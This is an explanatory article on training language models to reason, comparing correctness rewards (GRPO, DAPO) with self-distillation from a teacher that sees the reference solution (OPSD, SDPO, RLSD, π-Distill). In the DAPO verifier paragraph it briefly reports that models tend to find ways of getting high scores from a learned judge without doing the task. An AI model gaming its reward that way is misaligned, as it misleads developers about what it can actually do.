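# Combining correctness rewards with guidance from a reference solution when training language models to reason

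## Correctness rewards and teachers that have seen the answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the dominant way of training a language model to reason about mathematics and code. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Each attempt receives a single verdict, even if it runs to thousands of words. Many training problems also come with a worked solution, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers proposed many ways to draw more detailed guidance from it, often through a second copy of the model that has the solution in its prompt. Much of the disagreement about these methods stems from the fact that the solution is available during training but not when the finished model is used.

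A language model generates text in tokens, which are pieces about as long as a short word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. One complete attempt at a problem is called a rollout. Because the draws are random, the same model can solve a problem in one rollout and fail in the next.

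A verifier is a program that checks the result, by running tests for code or by comparing the final answer with a stored one for mathematics. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua University, uses a reward of +1 if the two answers are equivalent and −1 if they are not. To keep the comparison simple, its developers rewrote their problems so that every answer is a whole number. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asks for a + b + c. They chose a fixed rule because models tend to find ways of getting high scores from a learned judge without doing the task. But because the rule checks only the final answer, a sound argument with a slip in the last line scores the same as nonsense, and a lucky guess earns the full reward.

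### Scoring whole attempts

The common algorithm for RLVR is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well an attempt will go and measures each attempt against the prediction. GRPO drops that network and measures the rollouts against each other. For each problem the model samples a group of rollouts (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DAPO*, 8 in several later papers), and each rollout gets a reward. *DeepSeekMath* still took the reward from a learned model; in RLVR it comes from the verifier. Rollout i then receives an advantage:

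A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes the tokens of that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change any one token's probability.

If two of eight rollouts in a group are correct, and the reward is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433 if the variance is calculated by dividing by the group size, as in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024). Dividing by one less than the group size gives 0.463 and slightly smaller advantages. Using 0.433, each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Rewards of +1 and −1 would produce the same advantages, because the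 formula cancels any shift or stretch of the reward scale.

Every token in a rollout is then assigned the rollout's number. *DAPO* allows rollouts of up to 20,480 tokens, so the same +1.73 may apply to the step that solved the problem, an approach the model later abandoned and thousands of tokens of routine algebra. Over many rollouts, useful steps should appear more often in successes than in failures, so the average update should favour them, but this process is slow and needs many samples. This is the credit assignment problem, the first reason for wanting a finer signal.

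*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on this kind of training, notes that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages on questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. If only one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each; with four correct, the values are +1 and −1. Some researchers remove the division for that reason. The textbook adds that a drawback of removing it is that a rare success on a hard question counts for less.

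If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when all eight succeed, though the model then has less left to learn. Groups in which every rollout fails are common on problems near the edge of a model's ability. A model that solves a problem one time in twenty will fail all of eight independent rollouts with probability 0.95⁸, or 66 per cent, and all of sixteen with probability 44 per cent. *DAPO* discards both kinds of group and keeps sampling until the batch is full, which makes each update more useful, but the model still learns nothing from the hardest problems. Other methods use the reference solution for these problems.

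### Stronger teachers and better informed ones

Distillation provides a denser training signal than a correctness reward. It trains one model, the student, to reproduce the token probabilities of another, the teacher, so the student has a target at every token instead of a single reward at the end. In the older form of distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. When the student is later used, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes, which it has not practiced recovering from. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias.

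On-policy distillation removes the mismatch. The student writes a rollout, the teacher computes the probabilities it would have given to the next token at each position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) set out the general method, and *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines the field as guidance from a teacher on text that the student produced. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares the options to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing games without a coach and hearing only who won. The older form of distillation is like watching a grandmaster, whose positions a beginner will seldom reach. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the beginner's own moves.

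The developers of Qwen3, a family of open models used in much of this research, trained their smaller models by distillation from larger ones, first off-policy and then on-policy. According to Wang and colleagues, this achieved gains comparable to those from reinforcement learning in about a tenth of the computing time.

In that arrangement the teacher is a stronger model, though not necessarily a larger one. In one test in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, teacher and student had the same architecture and size, but the teacher did better (20.5 per cent correct, against the student's 14.4) because it had already been fine-tuned on the same set of school arithmetic problems. Someone still has to obtain the stronger model and run it alongside the student, and the usual method requires the two to share a vocabulary.

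An informed teacher avoids both requirements. It is the student's own network with extra material in the prompt, such as a full solution, a final answer or an error message from a failed program. This material is called privileged information. Robert and Qader (2026), in their review *One Symptom, Three Levers*, call the teacher "no stronger than the student, only better informed". Their toy example of a prompt contains the question "What is 3 × 4?", the answer "12", and an instruction to produce one's own reasoning after reading the solution. The teacher processes the student's finished rollout in one pass, without having to write anything, and gives a probability for every candidate token at every position. Training the student by comparing these probabilities with its own is called self-distillation, and it is the basis of the methods OPSD and SDPO.

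*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a stronger teacher from an informed one by their inputs. The student's probability for a token depends on the problem and the text so far. A stronger teacher has different parameters but the same inputs, so a student with enough capacity could in principle learn to do what it does. An informed teacher also receives privileged information, and some of what it does depends on that information, which the student lacks regardless of its capacity.

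### The two directions of KL divergence

Matching probabilities requires a measure of how far apart two distributions lie. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is not symmetric. Write P_T for the teacher's probabilities and P_S for the student's:

- Forward KL, or KL(P_T ‖ P_S), is the sum over tokens of P_T × log(P_T / P_S).
- Reverse KL, or KL(P_S ‖ P_T), is the sum over tokens of P_S × log(P_S / P_T).

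Suppose only two tokens are possible, "So" and "Wait". The teacher gives each a probability of 0.5, while the student gives "So" 0.99 and "Wait" 0.01. With natural logarithms, the forward KL is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.01) = −0.34 + 1.96, or about 1.61. The reverse KL is 0.99 × log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.5) = 0.68 − 0.04, or 0.64.

The student here gives almost no probability to "Wait", a token that the teacher would write half the time. The forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so "Wait" gets half of the weight, and the penalty grows without limit as the student's probability for it approaches zero. The reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so "Wait" barely affects the sum, and the penalty never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however small that probability gets. If the two distributions are swapped, the reverse KL becomes the larger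 one at 1.61, because the student then gives half its probability to "Wait", which the teacher would almost never write.

Minimising the forward KL pushes a student to cover everything the teacher might write, while minimising the reverse KL tends to make it settle on one of the teacher's options. The choice matters because the student generally can't perfectly match a teacher that has seen the answer. If it could, both divergences would reach zero and the choice would matter little.

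### One update rule for both signals

The reward and the teacher look like different kinds of training, but both can take the form of a weight on each token. *DeepSeekMath* used such a form to compare methods, and Yang and colleagues apply it to self-distillation. For rollouts that the student samples:

change in parameters ∝ average over rollouts of Σ_t w_t × ∇ log P_S(y_t)

Here y_t is the token at position t, and ∇ log P_S(y_t) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more likely in its context. The weight w_t sets how far to move and whether to go forwards or backwards. In GRPO, leaving aside its limit on large changes, w_t is the advantage A, the same for every token of the rollout. In self-distillation with the reverse KL, it is

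w_t = log P_T(y_t) − log P_S(y_t)

This is positive where the privileged information makes the student's token more likely and negative where it makes it less likely. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes the teacher's log-probabilities as a dense reward. The expression does not include the verifier's reward, so even if an informed teacher has the correct answer in its prompt, the weight it supplies does not depend on whether the rollout ended correctly.

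In the worked group above, the student gave two tokens a probability of 0.2 each. The informed teacher gives the first 0.6 and the second 0.05.

| Rollout | Teacher's probability for the token | Weight from the reward | Weight from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.6 | +1.73 | +1.10 |
| Correct | 0.05 | +1.73 | −1.39 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | −0.58 | +1.10 |
| Wrong | 0.05 | −0.58 | −1.39 |

In the second and third rows, the reward's and teacher's signs disagree, and it isn't obvious which to trust more. The third row could be a good step in an attempt that went wrong later, in which case the teacher's sign is better. The second could be part of a valid solution that differs from the reference, in which case the teacher would train the student not to use a method that works. When every attempt in a group fails, the reward weights are all zero, leaving only the teacher's weight.

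The forward KL gives another formula with the same signs. Its weight is the ratio P_T/P_S. Subtracting 1 from this ratio leaves the average update unchanged and gives +2 for the first token and −0.75 for the second. Implementations often compute the divergence over the whole vocabulary, which pushes every candidate token up or down at every position, including those the student did not choose. These versions don't use the reward either.

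### Copying an expert who sees more

The use of extra information in training is older than language models. Robert and Qader trace it to the theory of learning using privileged information, which Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist introduced in 2009. For example, a classifier might train on X-rays together with doctors' written reports, then be used on X-rays alone. In 2015 David Lopez-Paz and colleagues connected this idea with distillation. In their approach, a teacher learns from the privileged information, and a student without access to it learns from the teacher's graded predictions.

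A hint that the student cannot fully use does limited harm when the student is a classifier, but it can do more when the student has to take a sequence of actions. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) connects self-distillation to what Luca Weihs and colleagues described in 2021 as the imitation gap, where a policy that copies an expert with richer observations can perform badly once it has to act without them. Suppose an electrician knows which of three identical cables is dead and cuts it at once. An apprentice who copies the electrician without knowing which cable is dead learns to cut one at random and is wrong two times in three. The apprentice should use a voltage tester first, but can't learn this from imitation alone because the electrician never needs one.

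Hossain and colleagues state the corresponding result for language models. Under the forward KL, the best possible student matches the average of the teacher's distributions over all the references that might accompany the problem. The remaining loss equals the mutual information between the next token and the reference, which measures how much knowing the reference helps predict the token. Suppose a problem has two equally likely reference solutions, one that begins by factoring and one that begins by expanding, and the informed teacher gives probability 0.9 to the opening its reference uses. The best student gives each opening 0.5, leaving a loss of 0.37 that further training on the problem alone cannot remove. The student is also less certain than the teacher is with either reference, though an even split is reasonable here if both openings work.

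Real datasets usually pair each problem with a single reference. Yang and colleagues, who prove the same decomposition, argue that averaging over references still makes sense because the reference remains uncertain for a student that can neither see it nor derive it from the problem. That is a fair description of new problems. On the training problems, however, a large enough student could still lower the loss by memorising which reference belongs to which problem, and this would not help it on other problems.

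The theorem also doesn't show how large the gap is in practice. Hossain and colleagues cut the student's rollouts short and let the model continue from the same point with and without the reference. With a Qwen3 model of 1.7 billion parameters, on rollouts that had originally failed, 77 per cent of continuations reached the right answer with the reference and 37 per cent without. On rollouts that had originally succeeded, the figures were 99 and 95 per cent. At 4 billion parameters, the gap on failed rollouts was smaller, at 67 per cent with the reference and 50 per cent without. The informed teacher's advantage is thus greatest where the student is already going wrong.

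### Measuring the results

Many papers in this field report scores on AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. One year's contest has thirty questions with whole-number answers, which are easy for a verifier to check, but thirty questions are too few to give a precise score. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, and if a model has an even chance on every question, its score on one pass through the contest has a standard deviation of √(0.25/30), or about 9 points. Robert and Qader report spreads of up to 15 points between two runs that differ only in the random seed, and they regard a 3-point gain from a single run as usually noise.

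The usual remedy is avg@k, the mean accuracy over k attempts at each question. *DAPO* uses avg@32, which would reduce the 9 points to about 1.6. Averaging reduces only the random variation between attempts at the same question. It doesn't account for the choice of the thirty questions, and a model that does well on this year's set may not do well on the next. It also doesn't correct the other distortions that Robert and Qader list. Some models saw AIME 2024 problems in pre-training and can complete half of the problem statements from memory. Even a random reward can raise the scores of Qwen models, though not those of Llama or OLMo models. Scores also depend on which checkpoint is reported. In one OPSD run, the best checkpoint scored 43.9 on AIME 2025 and the last one scored 41.1.

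A second measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. It can distinguish models that have the same avg@k. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half averages 50 per cent, as does a model that solves every problem half the time. With eight attempts, the first model's pass@8 is still 50 per cent, while the second's is 99.6 per cent. Researchers working on self-distillation therefore use pass@k to check whether training has narrowed the range of solutions a model can find. In GRPO with groups of eight, the expected share of problems on which every attempt fails is 1 minus pass@8.

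In an early and much-discussed result, *DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of majority votes over many samples but not pass@k. The researchers concluded that training had made the model more reliable at producing answers it could already reach, without improving its fundamental abilities. They tested one model of 7 billion parameters on two benchmarks, and they suspected that their narrow choice of training questions partly explained the lack of improvement in pass@k. If the finding holds more widely, the reward alone will not teach a model to solve problems that it never solves in any number of attempts, and the correct reasoning has to come from another source.

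## The case for training the model to match an informed teacher

If correctness rewards mainly make a model more reliable at what it can already do, one response is to drop the reward and train on the informed teacher's predictions alone. The teacher provides a training signal even on failed attempts, and a single rollout is enough. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) base the idea on how people study, since someone stuck on a problem can read the solution, work out why it is right and see where their attempt went wrong. Language models often find it easier to evaluate an answer than to produce one, and Zhao and colleagues conjecture that making sense of a given solution is easier too. If so, the model's predictions should be better with the solution in the prompt than without it, and the student can learn from the difference.

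### OPSD step by step

In On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), the student receives a problem and writes one rollout of at most 1,024 tokens. The informed teacher is a copy of the model frozen at its initial parameters, with the reference solution in its prompt. At each position in the rollout, the teacher assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, about 150,000 tokens for Qwen3. The loss is the forward KL from teacher to student, averaged over the positions.

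Robert and Qader work out that each update moves a token's logit (the raw score that the student converts into a probability) in proportion to P_T − P_S, the teacher's probability for that token minus the student's. Freezing the teacher gives the student a fixed target and helps keep it close to the original model.

Most OPSD rollouts are cut off at 1,024 tokens, before they reach an answer. Zhao and colleagues explain on their project page that OPSD doesn't use the verifier because it would usually have no answer to check. They defend the short limit by arguing that a solution's important choices come early. Once the student has written enough, the teacher can predict what follows with or without the reference solution, so it has less to correct. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens didn't consistently improve results with the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

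Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write long exploratory reasoning before answering. Zhao and colleagues turned it off for the student and on for the teacher, because that pairing produced the largest divergence on mathematical words and the best scores. They then tested the trained model with thinking mode on. With this setup, it is unclear whether the student learned from the solution or from the teacher's way of writing in thinking mode.

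The divergence was much larger on words such as "wait", "maybe" and "so" than on mathematical ones. In the chosen pairing, the mean KL for the 1.7B model was 0.85 at stylistic words and 0.14 at mathematical words, and for the 8B model it was 0.79 and 0.06. To stop style from dominating the training, Zhao and colleagues cap each vocabulary entry's contribution at a threshold τ:

loss at one position = Σ_v min( P_T(v) × log(P_T(v) / P_S(v)), τ )

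Without the cap, the 1.7B model's score on AIME 2024 collapsed during training, but the cap can also push the student away from the teacher. In the earlier example, the teacher gave "So" and "Wait" 0.5 each and the student gave them 0.99 and 0.01, which makes the two terms −0.34 and 1.96. If τ is 1, the term for "Wait" is capped at 1 and no longer changes with small changes in the student's probability. Only the term for "So" still affects the update, and minimising it makes "So" more likely and "Wait" less likely. An uncapped update would raise the logit of "Wait" in proportion to 0.49, whereas the capped one lowers it in proportion to 0.005. The capped update is about a hundred times weaker, but it goes in the wrong direction on the tokens whose probability is most underestimated by the student relative to the teacher. *When Clipping Reverses Correction* (2026) examines how this kind of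 capping fails and treats it as an obstacle to making OPSD's gains last.

### Contest scores, tokens and time

Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on problems and solutions from the public OpenThoughts collection, for 100 steps of 32 rollouts each. They compared OPSD with GRPO and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the reference solutions. The table shows avg@12 averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

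| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | GRPO, best | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

Fine-tuning on the reference solutions made every model worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the solutions being concise, which led the models to reason more briefly. OPSD used the same solutions without this decline, which is good evidence that the student should not simply copy the reference.

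The case for OPSD over GRPO is weaker. When each method's best checkpoints are compared, OPSD leads by 5.7 points at 1.7B but only by 0.9 and 0.8 at the larger sizes, where its final checkpoints score below GRPO's best. The last column also takes the best checkpoint separately for each contest, and no single OPSD checkpoint reaches the average shown. Twelve attempts at each of ninety questions leave a random error of up to 1.5 points in an average, so the two small leads could easily be chance. The lead at 1.7B is too large to be chance, but GRPO had stalled in that run. Within 100 steps, more than half of its batches had no variation in reward. A baseline with DAPO's resampling would have been a harder test.

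The abstract of *Self-Distilled Reasoner* for the ICLR 2026 conference claims 4 to 8 times the token efficiency of reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO. The version in the ICML 2026 proceedings also claims greater token efficiency but gives no number. In its experiments, GRPO sampled eight rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens for each problem and OPSD sampled one rollout of up to 1,024, so GRPO could generate up to 125 times as many tokens per problem.

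Generating text is only part of the computation, however. OPSD has to run each rollout through the teacher as well as the student and compare two tables of about 150 million probabilities for a full-length rollout. Robert and Qader cite a measurement on Qwen3-8B in which an OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step took 11.2, with both methods on an equal budget and eight H100 processors. At those speeds, OPSD saves time only if it needs fewer than 54 per cent as many steps as GRPO. It may well need that few, since Zhao and colleagues trained OPSD for 100 steps and GRPO for 500. An OPSD run on the 1.7B model takes about fifteen minutes on four H100s. Zhao and colleagues warn that performance can collapse after step 100, so running OPSD for longer is risky.

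### Learning from feedback and from successful attempts

OPSD needs a dataset with worked solutions. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which appeared within days of OPSD, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues introduce Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which obtains the privileged information during training instead. The student writes a group of rollouts, as in GRPO, and the verifier checks them. The teacher then scores each failed rollout with extra material in its prompt. This can be a successful rollout from the same group or the output of the failed program, such as a division-by-zero error with the line number and the input that caused it. A successful rollout serves as its own reference. SDPO therefore still uses the reward, to determine which rollouts the teacher is shown as correct solutions.

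Basic SDPO minimises the reverse KL, so a developer can convert a GRPO program to SDPO by replacing its advantages with the log-ratio weights given earlier. To make training more stable, Hübotter and colleagues switch to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. They also save memory by computing it over only the 100 most likely tokens, plus a term for the remainder. Since GRPO and SDPO both generate a whole group of rollouts, the teacher's extra pass adds little to the time per step.

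The best divergence seems to differ between the two methods. Zhao and colleagues tried all three with the 1.7B model, which started at 36.7 on AIME 2025. After 50 steps, forward KL had raised the score to 43.9, reverse KL to 37.5 and Jensen–Shannon to 36.9. After 100 steps, the reverse KL run had fallen to 35.0, below its starting score.

SDPO's teacher changes slowly during training. One version is a running average of the student's parameters, and another mixes the current model with the initial one. On coding problems, students trained with these teachers reached best accuracies of 49.3 and 50.6 per cent respectively, compared with 48.8 for a frozen teacher. When the teacher was always the current student with feedback in its prompt, the best accuracy was 36.1 per cent and training eventually diverged. Keeping the teacher from following the student too closely therefore mattered far more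 than letting it improve.

The main result is on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems from February to May 2025. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9 per cent of them before training, 41.2 per cent after GRPO and 48.8 per cent after SDPO, a lead of 7.6 points averaged over three runs. SDPO also reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated attempts. Training and evaluation used the same problems, but half of each problem's tests were held back during training. The lead is therefore on new tests for problems the model had trained on, and Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* that it does not extend to unseen problems.

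Hübotter and colleagues also tried to separate the value of the feedback from the value of having a signal at every token. They averaged SDPO's weights over each rollout, giving every token in it the same weight, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, and the full version did better again, so both the feedback and the token-level signal seem to contribute. Combining two kinds of feedback also helped. After 60 steps, students reached 39.9 per cent when the teacher was given only the program's output, 42.6 when it was given only a successful rollout, and 48.3 when it was given both. Adding the student's failed attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered the last figure to 44.5, apparently because it biased the teacher towards that attempt.

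For science questions and tool use, the environment returned only a reward, so successful rollouts were the only reference. Across two models and five subjects, SDPO averaged 70.2 per cent and GRPO 66.6. Much of SDPO's lead comes from chemistry with the Olmo3-7B-Instruct model, where it scored 80.0 and GRPO 56.7. Over the other nine combinations, SDPO's average lead is about one point, and GRPO was ahead in biology with both models.

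The strongest evidence for learning from feedback comes from problems that the model almost never solves. Hübotter and colleagues chose nine programming problems that Qwen3-8B had less than a 3 per cent chance of solving in 64 attempts. They kept only problems that at least one of the tested methods eventually solved. They ran SDPO on each problem separately, updating the model after every 16 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 41.5 per cent for sampling repeatedly from the unchanged model and 35.6 per cent for keeping past feedback in the prompt. Only SDPO solved one of the problems, after 321 attempts. GRPO could not have learned anything before the first success. On most of these problems, the teacher never wrote a correct program after a single round of feedback, yet its token-by-token corrections still helped the student improve.

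How well the method works depends on how well the model uses what is in its prompt. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with the size of the Qwen3 model, but SDPO did worse than GRPO with the older Qwen2.5-1.5B. Combining SDPO's weights with GRPO's advantages helped the 0.6B model but slightly hurt the 8B one. Hübotter and colleagues suggest that the reward can be "actively harmful" when the initial model is strong. This is about the strongest claim anyone makes for matching the teacher, and the evidence for it is a small difference on one benchmark.

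### When matching a teacher is the same as following the reward

There is also a theoretical argument that matching a suitable teacher and maximising the reward come to the same thing. Adhinarta and colleagues set it out for a single problem with a reward R of 1 or 0. The ideal teacher is the student's own distribution over whole rollouts, reweighted by the reward:

P*(y) = P_S(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

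Here y is a rollout, Z makes the probabilities sum to 1, and β controls how heavily the teacher is weighted toward successful rollouts. A smaller β gives a teacher that succeeds more often but differs more from the student. For a given β, the teacher maximizes expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the student.

Suppose the student solves the problem a quarter of the time and β is 1. The ideal teacher's distribution multiplies the probability of each correct rollout by e (2.72) before normalising. Z is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 2.72 = 1.43, and the ideal teacher succeeds 48 per cent of the time. Under the reverse KL, the weight on a rollout is log(P*/P_S), which is +0.64 if the rollout is correct and −0.36 if it is wrong. Under the forward KL, the weight is P*/P_S, which is 1.90 or 0.70. Both weights are a positive multiple of the reward plus a constant, and the constant drops out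 of the average update. Both updates therefore point in the same direction as the policy gradient, which GRPO estimates from samples and along which expected reward rises fastest.

The ideal teacher would also solve the credit assignment problem, because its log ratio at each token depends on how that token changes the student's chance of success. In the same example, a token that raises the chance from 25 to 50 per cent gets a weight of +0.26, one that lowers it to 10 per cent gets −0.20, and one that leaves it unchanged gets zero. This teacher would still provide a signal if the student had a small chance of success but failed all eight rollouts in a group.

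All of this assumes that a copy of the model with a solution in its prompt behaves approximately like P*. Adhinarta and colleagues trace this assumption to 2026 work by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues. The assumption is demanding because P* differs from the student only in giving more probability to correct rollouts, so two correct solutions that are equally likely under the student must also be equally likely under P*. A model with one particular solution in its prompt will probably give more probability to rollouts that resemble that solution, including some wrong ones, than to correct rollouts that take a different approach. When Adhinarta and colleagues compared the actual updates of OPSD and SDPO with the policy gradient, they found only weak agreement.

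The argument also doesn't apply to problems where the student's chance of success is exactly zero. Reweighting can't give probability to a correct rollout that had none, so P* is identical to P_S and the student has nothing to learn. An informed teacher might still help by introducing steps from the reference, but the equivalence with the policy gradient gives no reason to expect this. Other researchers have used the connection to design new methods. *β-OPSD*, for example, derives its training rule from policy optimisation and reports an average gain of 5.74 points over plain OPSD at 1.7B.

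### Training the teacher as well

OPSD assumes that the model already knows how to use a solution in its prompt. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, found that models below the frontier often have to learn this first. Their method, π-Distill, therefore uses the verifier's reward to train the teacher along with the student. The two share one set of parameters. The teacher writes the rollouts, and training maximises a weighted sum of two objectives:

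- Teacher: expected reward of the teacher's rollouts − β × KL(P_T ‖ P_S), with the student held fixed.
- Student: expected reward on the same rollouts, reweighted by the student's probability for each − β × KL(P_T ‖ P_S), with the teacher held fixed.

The teacher's objective has weight α and the student's has weight 1 − α. Both contain the same KL term, but in the teacher's objective it pulls the teacher towards behaviour to which the student already assigns high probability, and in the student's it pulls the student towards the teacher. Even when α is 1 and only the teacher's objective counts, the student can improve because the two share parameters. When the teacher writes the rollouts, some can succeed on problems where the student would always fail. The student then trains on text it didn't write, which brings back some exposure bias, and pulling the teacher towards the student is meant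 to limit this.

Penaloza and colleagues also test a version in which the student generates the rollouts and is trained to maximise reward minus β × KL(P_S ‖ P_T). They call it OPSD, although Zhao and colleagues' method of the same name has no reward term. If the student could represent any distribution, the optimum would be proportional to P_T × exp(R/β). This has the same form as the ideal teacher, with the informed teacher in place of the student. Because the reward does the reweighting explicitly, the informed teacher no longer has to distinguish success from failure by itself.

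They tested both methods on agents, models that complete a task over several turns by calling software tools. Many companies hide the reasoning of their strongest models and show only the actions, so the privileged information was a record of a stronger model's successful actions. They used this record in full, with the details removed, or as a summary written by the model in training. The baseline was the usual approach of fine-tuning on the stronger model's output and then applying reinforcement learning. To give the baseline its best chance, they took the records from DeepSeek-chat-v3.1, an open model, and included its full reasoning in the baseline's training data.

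With Qwen3-8B, both methods beat that baseline on TravelPlanner, a test of trip planning, and on the retail part of τ-Bench, which simulates customer service. Across three models from two families, π-Distill beat it consistently, while the other method did so only in some cases. The evaluation used 180 TravelPlanner tasks and 115 τ-Bench retail tasks that were not in the training set, so it tests generalisation better than SDPO's coding result does. But both objectives include the reward, so these results support combining it with an informed teacher more than they support matching the teacher alone. The records also came from a stronger model, so neither method shows that a model can improve using only what it could work out for itself. π-Distill did best when the privileged information was useful to the teacher without moving its behaviour too far from the student's.

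## The case for letting the reward set the direction and the reference only the size of each update

In OPSD and SDPO, the informed teacher determines which tokens become more likely, even in rollouts that end in a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues see this as the flaw in both methods. In their alternative, RLSD (RLVR with Self-Distillation), the reward alone determines whether a token's probability goes up or down, and the teacher adjusts only the size of the change.

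Yang and colleagues argue that the signal for an update's direction has to be reliable, even if it is the same for a whole rollout, because a step in the wrong direction makes the model worse. The size of a step is less critical, so a signal that differs from token to token is useful there even if it is noisy. The verifier provides the reliable signal for direction, and the teacher provides the token-level signal for size. But the teacher's numbers partly reflect a reference that the student can't see, and Yang and colleagues blame the decline of self-distilled models on using those numbers to set the direction.

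However, the verifier is reliable for whole rollouts but not for single tokens. If an attempt contains a sound step but later fails, RLSD can only reduce the penalty on that step.

### From a ratio to a weight

RLSD begins like GRPO: it samples eight rollouts for each problem and computes an advantage A for each rollout. The teacher is a recent copy of the student with the correct final answer in its prompt. P_T and P_S are again the teacher's and the student's probabilities for a token.

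If the rollout is correct, a token that the answer makes likelier should get more of the credit, so the weight is P_T/P_S. If the rollout is wrong, the same token should get less of the blame, so the weight is P_S/P_T. One formula covers both cases:

w_t = (P_T(y_t) / P_S(y_t))^sign(A)

The ratio can be enormous. A token that goes from a probability of 0.001 to 0.5 would count five hundred times over. RLSD therefore clips the weight to the range from 0.8 to 1.2 and mixes it with the uniform weight of GRPO:

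token's advantage = A × [(1 − λ) + λ × clip(w_t, 0.8, 1.2)]

With λ at 0, this is GRPO. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a token has P_S = 0.2 and P_T = 0.5. In a correct rollout, the ratio P_T/P_S is 2.5, which the clip reduces to 1.2, so the token's advantage is (0.5 + 0.5 × 1.2) × A, or 1.1 times A. In a wrong rollout, the inverted ratio P_S/P_T is 0.4, which the clip raises to 0.8, so the advantage is 0.9 times A. In the earlier group with two successes in eight, the token's advantage would be +1.90 in a correct rollout and −0.52 in a wrong one, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO. Self-distillation with the reverse KL would give the token +0.92 in both.

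The pseudocode for RLSD clips the weight on both sides. The paper's final objective instead takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped products, as PPO does. When the advantage is negative, this would leave large penalties uncapped.

### Why the ratio might measure credit

Yang and colleagues interpret the ratio as a measure of evidence. Write r for the reference answer. If the model's predictions with and without r belonged to one consistent probability model, Bayes' theorem would give:

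P_T(y_t) / P_S(y_t) = P(r | problem, text including y_t) / P(r | problem, text before y_t)

A ratio of 2.5 would then mean that writing the token made the reference answer 2.5 times as probable. In the paper's example problem, 2x + 3 = 7, writing "2x = 4" makes the answer x = 2 much more probable, writing "5x = 7" makes it less probable, and a word such as "therefore" changes little. Multiplying the ratios across a whole rollout gives the total change in the answer's probability.

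This is the best argument for using likelihood as credit, because it brings the informed teacher close to the ideal one described earlier, whose weights depend on how each token changes the student's chance of success. But it assumes that the model is consistent. In a consistent model, a ratio of 2.5 is possible only if the answer had a probability of at most 40 per cent before the token, since it can't exceed 100 per cent afterwards. Once a student has almost derived the answer, there should therefore be no large ratios in the rest of its rollout. A real model with an answer in its prompt may also just change its wording, for example by writing "according to the hint", which raises some ratios for reasons unrelated to correctness. Yang and colleagues accept that the assumption may fail, and point out that their guarantee about signs doesn't depend on it.

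### How far the sign guarantee goes

That guarantee holds because the weight on A is always positive. The weight is a ratio of two probabilities, clipped to at least 0.8 and then mixed with 1. Multiplying A by it can't change A's sign, so every token's advantage is positive in a correct rollout and negative in a wrong one. RLSD also applies the weight only to tokens that the student wrote, whereas OPSD compares the whole vocabulary at each position and can promote a phrase that the student would never have tried.

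The proof establishes only the sign of each token's contribution to a parameter update. An update sums these contributions, so their relative sizes also affect its direction. Yang and colleagues therefore claim more than the proof supports when they conclude that the reference mathematically cannot influence that direction.

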